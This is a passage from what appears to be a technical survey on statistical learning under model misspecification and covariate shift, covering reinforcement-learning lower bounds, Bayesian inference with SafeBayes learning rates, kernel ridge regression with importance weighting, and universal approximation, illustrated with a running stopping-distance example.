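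For the general argument, let the rival be $\bar f$. Wherever $f$ differs from $\bar f$ by at least $3\varepsilon$, $f$ is at least $2\varepsilon$ from the truth, while $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon$ away. So $f$ has the larger error at every input included in the comparison, and a smaller error at some inputs can no longer offset a large error at others. The learner doesn't know which member is $\bar f$, but it takes the worst case over all rivals, which include $\bar f$. The score of $\bar f$ is low because, on average, no rival has a smaller error where the two disagree.

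The winner's total excess over $\bar f$ on the inputs that count is therefore at most of order $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$ in training. The shift can multiply this by $C$, but it still goes to zero with more data. On the discarded inputs, the winner is within $3\varepsilon$ of $\bar f$ and so within $4\varepsilon$ of the truth, which contributes at most $16\varepsilon^2$. Adding back the $\varepsilon^2$ that $\bar f$ itself may contribute gives

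$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\ \le\ 17\varepsilon^2+O\!\left(C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The factor $C$ remains in the second term because regions that are rare in training have few examples. With unlimited data, empirical risk minimization has a test error of at most $C\varepsilon^2$, so the new guarantee is better only when $C$ exceeds 17. A variant with $\tau=2\varepsilon$ reduces the 17 to 10, but its estimation error shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

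Amortila and colleagues also show how to apply the method without knowing $\varepsilon$, by trying a series of thresholds, each double the last. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and they do not expect the method to be tractable as it stands. They report no experiments and leave open how often amplification occurs in practice, so for now the result shows only that amplification is avoidable in principle.

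It is avoidable only because $\bar f$ is close to the truth *everywhere*. Suppose the family consists of the bad predictor alone. That predictor is close to the truth on average over the training inputs, with a mean squared error of 0.0025, but any method that has to return a member of this family will have a test error of 0.25. Error on held-out data from the training distribution measures only this average, and it would be the same for the good and bad predictors. A low validation error is therefore no evidence that the family contains a predictor that is close to the truth everywhere.

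### When the learner's own choices change the inputs

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent chooses actions and learns from the rewards. When it changes its *policy*, its rule for picking actions, it encounters different situations, so learning shifts the input distribution. Many methods fit a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward of each action in each situation, and then choose the actions with the highest predictions.

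Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider tasks of $H$ steps in which $d$ numerical features describe each situation and action. Suppose that, for every policy, some linear function of the features predicts the true values with an error of at most order $\sqrt{H/d}$. They prove that an agent may still need a number of trials that grows exponentially with $H$ to find a nearly optimal policy. This holds even when nothing is random and the agent knows in advance where each action leads. With a fixed distribution of situations, ordinary regression would need only a polynomial number of examples. One interpretation from Du and colleagues is that the agent doesn't know which distribution its errors should be small on.

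*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduces the argument to a *bandit* problem, a single choice among $k$ actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions are. A linear function whose coefficients are the rewarded action's feature vector predicts exactly 1 for that action and, because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, a value within $\varepsilon$ of 0 for each of the others.

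The linear family therefore contains a good approximation whichever action is best, so the features don't help the agent find that action. The agent has to try $(k+1)/2$ actions on average. With a million actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 11,000 features are enough for the construction, and the agent needs around half a million trials.

An agent could avoid misspecification here by adopting the family of all reward functions within $\varepsilon$ of a linear one, but the search would take just as long, because this family contains a function for every action that could be best. Lattimore and colleagues state their result for this family and note that a larger set of hypotheses can never make the worst case easier. Du and colleagues similarly point out that their lower bounds carry over to richer families that contain the linear functions, such as neural networks.

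In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) object that the features in the hard example are uninformative even though they permit an accurate approximation. They argue that the agent can find the rewarding action efficiently if a linear model approximates the rewards accurately enough everywhere. Du and colleagues had called their construction "not pathological" because almost all feature maps produce a hard case. Both claims can be true, because random features are typical of all possible features, but people design or train features so that actions with similar rewards have similar features.

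Lattimore and colleagues also show that an agent needs to try at most $4d\log\log d+16$ actions if it accepts a reward that falls short of the best by a little more than $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$. With $d=100$ features and an approximation error of $\varepsilon=0.001$, about 630 trials suffice for a shortfall of roughly 0.03, whether there are a thousand actions or a billion. The agent tries a small set of actions whose features allow accurate estimates of the coefficients in every direction, and fits a linear function to their rewards by least squares. An agent that requires a shortfall close to $\varepsilon$ may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with $d$.

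The factor of $\sqrt d$ does not appear in ordinary regression, where the squared error is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$ if new inputs come from the training distribution. This guarantee does not extend to an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, because the agent can favor actions whose rewards are overestimated. For longer tasks, Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. With $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the error by 10,000, and they believe that this dependence cannot be improved.

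### Data that cover every situation

Amortila and colleagues show that whether an agent can avoid amplification depends on the kind of coverage. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions. *Concentrability* means that no policy under consideration visits any combination of situation and action more than $C$ times as often as the record does. The family of value functions must also be nearly well-specified in a demanding sense. Each member generates training targets by adding its own prediction for the next step to the observed reward, and for every such set of targets, some member of the family must be within $\varepsilon$ of them.

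Under these conditions, replacing ordinary regression with disagreement-based regression in a standard algorithm lowers the permanent loss of reward from order $\varepsilon\sqrt C/(1-\gamma)$ to order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The square root appears because the loss is measured in reward rather than squared reward. For $C=100$, this is a tenfold improvement.

A weaker condition limits only how much the average squared error of the family's predictions can grow when the policy changes. For linear functions, this means that the record covers every direction in the space of features, though it may lack many individual situations. Amortila and colleagues extend the lower bounds above to this case and conclude that a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ is unavoidable. This fits the bandit example, where a few well-chosen actions cover all the feature directions but probably don't include the best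 action.

Amortila and colleagues obtain a similar result for agents that collect their own data, under a condition called *coverability*. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this condition requires only that a good sampling distribution exist, not that the agent have access to it. But according to *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier lower bound rules out any guarantee based on coverability alone when the learner has a set of policies and no assurance that a good one is among them. The result of Amortila and colleagues also requires value functions that are nearly correct.

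The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the combination of misspecification and poor coverage in offline learning among the field's hardest open problems. Poor coverage amplifies misspecification, and misspecification changes which situations the data need to cover. According to the survey, nobody has yet sharply characterized this interaction with algorithms that are both cautious about poorly covered situations and robust to model error.

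### Certainty about the wrong line

A learner that predicts badly after a shift would do less harm if it reported high uncertainty. Bayesian inference seems suited to this, because it returns a distribution over the family instead of a single member. It starts from a *prior* distribution, multiplies each member's prior probability by the likelihood of the data under that member, and rescales the results to give a *posterior*. A 95 percent *credible interval* contains the quantity of interest with a posterior probability of 95 percent.

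The calculation assumes that some member of the family produced the data. If none did, the posterior concentrates, under regularity conditions, on the member closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a result that Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits to Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), among others. Maximum likelihood converges to the same member.

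Suppose we again fit straight lines to stopping distances, using 10,000 recordings at 20 to 60 km/h, with distances that scatter by 5 metres. With a flat prior, the 95 percent credible interval for the average distance at 120 km/h is about 116.6 to 118.0 metres, but the true average is 180. More recordings at these speeds would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. The posterior is calculated on the assumption that some line is right, so it only expresses uncertainty about which line is best for town driving.

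The interval can have the wrong width even as a statement about the best approximation. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that the posterior approaches a bell curve with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ is the average curvature of the log loss at the best approximation. But the posterior is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, which varies from sample to sample with the "sandwich" covariance $V^{-1}DV^{-1}/n$, where $D$ is the variance across examples of the log loss's gradient at the same point. In a correct family $V=D$, so the two covariances are equal and a 95 percent credible interval contains the true parameter in about 95 percent of samples.

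Suppose someone estimates the average stopping distance at a single speed and assumes a standard deviation of 2 metres when it is really 4. The centre of the 95 percent credible interval then varies twice as much across samples as the posterior implies, so the interval contains the true average in only 67 percent of samples, whatever the sample size. If the real standard deviation is 1 metre, the interval contains the true average in 99.99 percent of samples. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that credible sets can be too small or too large, depending on the true distribution.

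Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best approximation at a certain rate, and derives the bell curve from that assumption, as *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains. The assumption matters for large families. Kleijn and van der Vaart also gave conditions under which this concentration happens, but it doesn't always.

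### Fifty correct points that make the fit worse

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; shorter journal version 2017) found a failure of this kind in ordinary linear regression, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The family consists of linear models that use the first $p$ of up to 50 features, with a prior over $p$ and the coefficients. Every model assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input.

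In the control experiment, the family is correct. The features are independent standard Gaussians, and the outcome is $0.1$ times the sum of the first four features plus noise with variance 1/40. In the other experiment, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, all features and the outcome are exactly zero. On tails, the point follows the same equation as before, but with noise variance 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40.

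This misspecification looks harmless because only the assumption of constant noise is false. The family contains the true regression function, and the all-zero points lie exactly on it. The model with four features and the right coefficients is the family's best approximation in both Kullback-Leibler divergence and squared error. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood would still recover the true regression function.

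In the control experiment, where the family was correct, standard Bayesian inference did very well. With the all-zero points, the posterior moved to models with more and more features, predicted badly and underestimated its own squared error. It recovered only at very large sample sizes. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of features from 50 to 100, the control results barely changed, but recovery with the all-zero points took a much larger sample. They think this strongly suggests, but does not prove, that inference would never recover with infinitely many features. Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that such a failure is possible, though for a much more artificial classification problem.

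A smaller version uses 100 data points and polynomials of degree up to 50. The true function is zero everywhere, and about half of the points lie at the origin, so they are perfectly accurate. Standard Bayesian inference fitted a curve that followed the noise, but it did very well when the points at the origin were left out.

This can happen because a Bayesian prediction mixes many members of the family and can behave unlike any of them. When all features are zero, the coefficients don't matter and the prediction spreads only as much as the assumed noise. At other inputs, uncertainty about the coefficients adds to the spread. A mixture of complicated models with little noise can therefore have a narrow spread at zero and a wider one elsewhere, as in the real data, while no single member can. The mixture gets a better log loss than the best member, so the posterior favours complicated models,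 even though their average estimates the mean poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. However, the misspecification makes both the squared error and the estimate of that error worse.

They call their design "evilly chosen" and say that whether similar failures occur in real data needs further study. But the trouble did not depend on the all-zero points being exactly at zero, and standard ways of choosing among models, including cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data.

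### Lowering the learning rate

The remedy of Grünwald and van Ommen is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, which they call the *learning rate*:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^n f_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. At $\eta=0.5$, two examples count as much as one does at $\eta=1$. In a single large linear model, $1/\eta$ acts exactly like the penalty in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero.

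Their *SafeBayes* algorithm chooses $\eta$ from the data. For each value on a grid from 1 down to 1/256, it predicts each example using the posterior formed from the earlier ones, and scores the prediction. In one version, the score is the average log loss of individual members drawn from the posterior. This removes the advantage that a mixture gains by predicting better than all of its members, which was behind the failure. The algorithm keeps the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. Choosing $\eta$ by Bayesian inference instead did not restrain the fit nearly enough.

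In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and fitted well. In the main experiment with the all-zero points, it needed about twice as many examples as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy, which is as good as one can expect when half of the points carry almost no information. Extra features hardly affected it, and with a correct family it was only slightly worse than the standard method. Grünwald (2012) proved that SafeBayes finds the best approximation, but the proof requires bounded ratios between the densities in the family and an average over successive posteriors, so it does not fully cover these experiments.

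Later work has mostly used the learning rate to correct the width of credible intervals. Jewson lists several ways of setting it for this purpose, such as matching the variation of estimates across resampled data. But the learning rate is a single number that rescales the whole posterior, so it generally can't give every parameter's interval the right width. If the intervals are too narrow for a slope and too wide for an intercept, any change to $\eta$ makes one of them worse. Newer methods therefore change the shape of the posterior to match the sandwich covariance. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes to address the same mismatch with bagging, which repeats the inference on resampled datasets and combines the results.

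Other researchers have replaced the log loss, which grows without limit as the probability assigned to an outcome approaches zero. Under log loss, a single outlier can determine which member of the family is closest. If 99 recorded stopping distances are 28 metres and a typing error turns the hundredth into 2,800, the best Gaussian has a mean of about 56 metres. Jewson reviews losses that limit the influence of such points. These losses generally change which member of a misspecified family is the best approximation. They also have no natural scale, so the analyst still has to set a learning rate.

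None of these corrections helps with the motorway prediction, because even an interval with perfect coverage would contain only the best approximation for town driving. Widening the credible interval to reach the true 180 metres would require lowering $\eta$ to about 1/8,000, and 10,000 recordings would then count as only one or two.

Jewson says that a better specified model would remove many of these problems and suggests machine learning and other flexible methods as ways to get one, but notes that even some very complex models can still be misspecified. It also matters which part of the model becomes more flexible. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, going from 50 to 100 features made the family more flexible in its means, which were already correct, but did not change its false assumption about the noise.

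## Do kernel methods remove the problem?

Making the means more flexible is more promising when the model gets the means wrong, as a straight line does when fitted to stopping distances. Kernel methods add this flexibility, and some kernels can approximate any continuous function. Such a kernel removes the problem if data are unlimited and the training inputs cover the test inputs. When the sample is limited, the learner in effect works with a smaller family, and the best member of that family still depends on the input distribution.

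### How a kernel defines a family

A *kernel* is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, $K(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/\gamma^2}$, equals 1 for two identical speeds. With a width $\gamma$ of 10 km/h, it drops to 0.37 for speeds 10 km/h apart and to 0.02 for speeds 20 km/h apart. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

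$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

so each recorded car contributes a bump centred on its own speed, and the learner chooses the heights of the bumps.

The kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS, contains all such sums, with bumps at any inputs, and the limits of these sums. It has a norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ that measures how irregular a function is. For the kernel $1+\min(x,x')$ on inputs between 0 and 1, the norm is simple:

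$$\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2=f(0)^2+\int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx.$$

The RKHS of this kernel is roughly the set of continuous functions for which that quantity is finite. A straight line from 0 to 1 has a squared norm of 1. The wave $\sin(2\pi x)$ has a squared norm of about 20, and a wave with ten times the frequency has a squared norm of about 2,000.

*Kernel ridge regression* minimizes the squared training loss plus a penalty on the norm:

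$$\hat f_\lambda=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *regularization strength*. A large $\lambda$ gives a flat function that depends only weakly on the data. A very small $\lambda$ lets the function fit the noise, since a sum of Gaussian bumps can pass through every training point if no two points have the same speed.

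The families of the earlier sections are special cases. The kernel $1+xx'$ produces the straight lines and $(1+xx')^2$ produces the quadratics.

### Approximating a function without containing it

A kernel is *universal* if functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed region as closely as desired. The kernel $1+\min(x,x')$ is universal on the interval from 0 to 1, because its RKHS contains every polynomial and polynomials can approximate any continuous function there. The RKHS still lacks some continuous functions, such as $\sqrt x$, which is so steep near zero that the integral of its squared slope is infinite.

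A function with a jump is even harder to approximate. Suppose the truth is 0 for inputs below ½ and 1 for inputs above it, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. A ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width $h$ centred on ½ has a mean squared error of $h/12$ and a squared norm of $1/h$. Narrowing the ramp brings the error arbitrarily close to zero, but a ramp with an error of 0.0001 already has a squared norm of about 830, and the jump itself would have an infinite norm.

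The Gaussian kernel is also universal, but its RKHS contains no discontinuous functions and no constant functions except zero. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) cite a textbook by Steinwart and Christmann (2008) for both facts in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*. A universal family can therefore lack a function as simple as "always 1", which the family of straight lines contains.

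### When the RKHS contains the truth

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the RKHS contains the true conditional mean $f^*$ and that the density ratio is at most $C$. Their bound depends on the kernel's *eigenvalues* $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$. Any function $f$ in the RKHS is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and the $j$-th pattern typically gets more irregular as $j$ increases. If the $j$-th pattern has coefficient $\theta_j$, it adds $\theta_j^2/\mu_j$ to the squared norm of $f$, so a pattern with a smaller eigenvalue adds more for the same coefficient.

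For ordinary, unweighted kernel ridge regression, they prove that the mean squared distance from the truth on the test inputs is, with high probability, at most

$$4\lambda C\,\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}^2\;+\;80\,\sigma^2C\,\frac{\log n}{n}\sum_{j=1}^\infty\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda C},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise and $\lambda$ must not be too small for the sample size. The first term is the error that the penalty causes by pulling the fit away from the truth. The second comes from the noise and shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

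The best compromise uses less regularization as $C$ grows. If the eigenvalues fall off like $1/j^2$, as they do for $1+\min(x,x')$, the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $C^{-1/3}n^{-2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $C=1{,}000$, that is a tenth of the best value without a shift. The resulting error is of order $(C/n)^{2/3}$, so 20,000 examples with $C=20$ give about the same error as 1,000 examples without a shift. Keeping the no-shift $\lambda$ would give a bound of order $C\,n^{-2/3}$, which is ten times larger at $C=1{,}000$.

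Ma and colleagues also show that, for some pair of input distributions, no method can do better than this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor, even if it knows both distributions. Weighting therefore can't improve the worst case by more than that. The learner only needs to know the ceiling $C$ to choose $\lambda$.

Under a shift, the way the learner controls the norm affects the error. Suppose the learner knows that the true function has a norm of 1 and picks the function with the lowest training loss among those with a norm of at most 1. Without a shift, this constrained least squares is as good as ridge regression. Under a shift, Ma and colleagues construct cases with eigenvalues like $1/j^2$ in which its error is at least of order $C^3/n^2$. Ignoring constants, with a million examples and $C$ around 10,000, this error would be at least about 1, while ridge regression would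 have an error of about 0.05.

Minimizing the training loss over this family fails even though the family contains the true function. The constraint forces the learner to compromise, and it does so where training inputs are common. Well-tuned ridge regression avoids this by using functions with a much larger norm than the true one. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the squared norm of the ridge estimates kept growing as $C$ increased.

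The failure requires a severe shift. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for constrained least squares exceeds the error of ridge regression only when $C$ is above $n^{4/7}$, which is about 2,700 for a million examples.

### Truncated weights for unbounded ratios

Even a mild shift can have an unbounded density ratio. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the test inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the training inputs follow one with variance 0.9. The ratio grows without limit far from the centre, but such inputs are so rare that the average squared ratio over the training inputs is only about 1.006.

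For cases like this, they assume only that the average squared weight is at most $V^2$. Their analysis of unweighted regression no longer works, so they weight the examples and reduce any weight above $\sqrt{nV^2}$ to that value. The error then has the same order as before, with $V^2$ in place of $C$ and additional logarithmic factors. The proof also assumes that a single bound holds for all the kernel's patterns, which Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, call difficult to verify.

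Gogolashvili and colleagues drop that assumption but place stricter conditions on the tails of the ratio. Their bounds show why truncation helps. When the true function is only just regular enough to belong to the RKHS, full weights with an unbounded ratio give a mean squared error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for any kernel, in the worst case their conditions allow. Truncating the weights brings the rate arbitrarily close to $n^{-2/3}$ when the kernel's eigenvalues decay like $1/j^2$.

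The density ratio is usually unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proposes a procedure for this case that combines density ratio estimation with weighted kernel regression.

### When the truth lies outside the RKHS

Gogolashvili and colleagues ask what happens if the RKHS does not contain the truth. They let the learner give each example an arbitrary weight $v(x)$ and show that, as the data grow and $\lambda$ shrinks, the estimate converges to

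$$\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\int\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2\,v(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx.$$

This is the best approximation for the training inputs when the weights are equal, and for the test inputs when the weights are the density ratio. Shimodaira had shown the same for parametric families, such as the straight lines fitted to a parabola.

The same thing can happen in families with infinitely many dimensions. An *additive* kernel produces sums of functions of single inputs, such as a function of speed plus a function of the state of the road. Suppose the true average distance is $3s+s^2$ metres on dry roads and $3s+2s^2$ on wet ones, where $s$ is again the speed in tens of kilometres per hour. Suppose also that rain is equally likely at all speeds. Rain then adds $s^2$ metres, but an additive model must add the same amount at every speed. The best additive model adds about 17 metres when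 fitted to cars at 20 to 60 km/h, and about 101 metres when fitted to cars at 80 to 120 km/h.

The result of Gogolashvili and colleagues requires the RKHS to contain a best approximation to the truth. No best approximation exists there if the kernel is universal and the truth lies outside the RKHS. With a universal kernel, functions in the RKHS can come as close to the truth as desired in mean square, so a best approximation would have to be at distance zero. It would then agree with the truth at practically every input, and the RKHS would count as containing the truth. For example, every ramp has a narrower one that is closer to the jump, so no ramp is the closest.

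Gogolashvili and colleagues make this observation themselves. They list kernels for which the best approximation can exist and differ from the truth, including polynomial kernels, additive kernels and kernels built from a fixed number of random features. Their conclusion that misspecified nonparametric models need weighting is therefore narrower than it sounds. They justify studying misspecification partly by citing cases where the model family is smooth but the true function is rough or discontinuous, and their theorem doesn't cover those cases if the kernel is universal.

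### Does the gap close with enough data?

There is a short argument that it does. Suppose the density ratio $w$ never exceeds $C$. Then for any estimate $\hat f$,

$$\int(\hat f-f^*)^2\,p_{\text{test}}\,dx=\int(\hat f-f^*)^2\,w\,p_{\text{train}}\,dx\ \le\ C\int(\hat f-f^*)^2\,p_{\text{train}}\,dx.$$

If the error under the training distribution tends to zero, so does the error under the test distribution, even without weighting. Error under the training distribution here means the distance from the true function over that whole distribution, not the average loss on the training examples. A function that passes through every noisy training point has zero training loss but can still be far from the true function.

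In misspecification amplification, $C$ multiplies a fixed approximation error, but with a universal kernel the quantity that it multiplies can shrink to zero.

Liu and Guo prove that weighted kernel methods with a suitable $\lambda$ converge to the true function even when it lies outside the RKHS, as long as it is bounded and has some minimal regularity. Without a shift, all the weights equal 1, so the theorem also covers ordinary kernel ridge regression under the training distribution. By the inequality above, unweighted regression then converges under any shift with a bounded ratio.

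Kernel methods converge more slowly when the target function is outside the RKHS. For a target with a jump, the kernel $1+\min(x,x')$ and uniform test inputs, Liu and Guo prove a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ in mean squared error, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for a typical function in the RKHS. At these rates, dividing the error by ten takes about 100 times as much data for the target with a jump, compared with about 32 times for the typical function in the RKHS.

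The argument also fails if the test inputs lie where there are no training inputs, because $C$ is then infinite. Suppose a model with a Gaussian kernel 10 km/h wide is trained on cars travelling at 20 to 60 km/h. At 120 km/h all its bumps have faded, so it predicts a stopping distance of almost zero unless the model includes a constant or a trend. The misspecified straight line predicted 117 metres, which was much closer to the true 180.

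### The curse of dimensionality

How much data "enough" means depends mostly on the number of inputs. For functions of smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives they have) in $d$ dimensions, the best mean squared error that any method can guarantee is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

With $s=1$ and constants ignored, this gives the following sample sizes.

| Number of inputs $d$ | Examples for an error of 0.1 | Extra data needed to halve the error |
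|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 1 million | 64 times |
| 20 | 100 billion | 2,048 times |

A function with only one derivative can behave differently in every small region, so the learner needs examples near every point where it has to predict. If we divide each input's range into ten parts, one input gives ten cells and twenty inputs give $10^{20}$.

Smoothness offsets dimension. With $s=10$ and $d=20$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and by the same rough count 100 examples would be enough. This explains why guarantees for a truth inside the RKHS look so much better. Gogolashvili and colleagues consider kernels, such as the Matérn kernels, whose RKHS consists of functions with $\eta$ derivatives, where $\eta$ must be greater than $d/2$. A function inside such an RKHS can therefore always be learned at a rate faster than $n^{-1/2}$, but with twenty inputs it must have more than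 ten derivatives. For these kernels, each added input strengthens the assumption that the family contains the truth.

A shift can make the rate worse still. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) studies functions with $s\le1$ and allows unbounded inputs. It measures how much of the test distribution falls where training inputs are sparse, using the largest exponent $\gamma^*$ such that the average of $p_{\text{train}}(x)^{-\gamma}$ over the test inputs is finite for every $\gamma<\gamma^*$. Up to logarithmic factors, the error shrinks at a rate whose exponent is the smaller of $\gamma^*$ and $2s/(2s+d)$.

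Suppose a single input ranges from 1 upwards, and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ in training and $1/x$ in testing. Then $\gamma^*=1/4$, and with $s=1$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 examples instead of 32. Zamolodtchikov obtains these rates with a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the outcomes of the closest training examples. If some labelled examples from the test distribution are also available, combining the two samples sometimes works better than using either alone.

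### The effective family at a finite sample size

Regularization is what makes a universal family usable on a limited sample, and it does so by ruling out most of the family in practice. If there is no shift and the data are unlimited but $\lambda$ stays fixed, kernel ridge regression multiplies the $j$-th pattern in the true function by $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$. With $\mu_j=1/j^2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, it keeps 99 percent of the first pattern, half of the tenth and 1 percent of the hundredth. The sum of these factors,

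$$\mathcal N(\lambda)=\sum_{j=1}^\infty\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda},$$

is the *effective dimension*, which roughly counts the parameters that the data still control. Here it is about 15. If $\lambda$ shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, a value of 0.01 suits about a thousand examples. A million examples would allow $\lambda=0.0001$ and an effective dimension of about 157.

So with a thousand examples, the infinite-dimensional family behaves much like a linear family with 15 parameters. This effective family is usually misspecified even if the RKHS contains the true function. Its best member minimizes the error over the training inputs plus the penalty, and the penalty has more influence where training inputs are rare. Changing the input distribution therefore changes the best member, as it changed the best line for the parabola.

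Weighting can correct for this. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that giving an example a weight $w(x_i)$ is equivalent to dividing its regularization by $w(x_i)$. An example with a weight of 20 gets a twentieth of the usual regularization, so the fit becomes more flexible where the test inputs are.

Their simulations with a Gaussian kernel fit this account. The training inputs were centred at 0 and the test inputs at 1.5. When the true function was smooth, unweighted regression with its best $\lambda$ was slightly better than weighted regression. Weighting helped when the true function was close to 0 between $x=-1$ and $x=1$ and rose almost vertically to 1 on either side. The kernel is universal in both cases, so the limit theorem about different best approximations can't explain the difference.

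In *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues found larger effects on real data. Using four datasets of recorded human activities, they trained on one person's data and tested on another's, with a Gaussian kernel and estimated weights.

| Dataset | Training examples | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
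|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 20,000 | 10 | 5.0 |
| HARChildren | 15,000 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| HHAR | 15,500 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| WISDM | 25,000 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

Weighting lowered the error by 38 to 51 percent, even with a universal kernel and thousands of examples. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) similarly reports that unweighted regression with a Gaussian kernel did poorly on every benchmark dataset under a simulated shift.

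The activity data are not a clean test of the theory, because two people may move differently while doing the same thing, which would change the relation between input and output too. Della Vecchia and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. If they used only the first person's data, they probably got a larger $\lambda$ than Ma and colleagues recommend under a shift, and less regularization might give part of the improvement without any weights.

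Saving computation can shrink the family further. Exact kernel ridge regression on $n$ training examples takes time proportional to $n^3$, so Della Vecchia and colleagues also tried placing bumps on only 1,100 to 1,800 of the examples. The resulting family is finite-dimensional and no longer universal. Errors on the four datasets were practically the same as with full weighted regression, and training on WISDM took 10 seconds instead of 56 minutes.

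*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that an unbiased estimate of the test loss generally requires weights even when fitting does not. Suppose a model of stopping distances has an average squared error of 1 for slow cars and 10 for fast ones. If 2 percent of the training cars and 40 percent of the test cars are fast, the average error is 1.18 on held-out training data but 4.6 on the test cars.

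## Do large neural networks remove the problem?

A kernel method uses a measure of similarity fixed in advance, but a *neural network* learns features from the data. In the simplest kind, each *hidden unit* computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the *activation function*. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Large networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and in large language models the average error due to limited size looks small. But the error can still be large on inputs that are rare in training.

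### The universal approximation theorem

Let $g$ be a continuous function on a bounded closed region $K$, and let $\varepsilon$ be any positive number. The theorem guarantees that some number $m$ of hidden units and some choice of weights satisfy

$$\Big|\,g(x)-\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big|<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }x\in K.$$

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for continuous S-shaped activation functions. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended it to every continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function. Later work covered the popular *ReLU*, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

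A ReLU network with one input produces a chain of straight segments. With four hidden units, it can connect the true stopping distances at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h and stay within 0.25 metres of the true curve between those speeds. Doubling the number of segments would cut the largest error to a quarter of its size.

The theorem applies only to inputs in $K$. Above 60 km/h, this network continues its last straight segment and predicts 138 metres at 120 km/h, when the true average is 180. Adding units between 20 and 60 km/h only raises that prediction towards 144. The family also contains networks that follow the true curve up to 120 km/h, but networks that continue in a straight line above 60 km/h fit the recordings from town equally well.

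The theorem also doesn't limit how large the network must be. If a function of twenty inputs can behave differently in each of $10^{20}$ cells, a network needs roughly that many parameters to approximate it. A network of practical size can approximate the true function well only if that function is much more regular. The theorem proves that good weights exist, but not that training on a finite sample will find them.

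### The case for "approximately" well-specified

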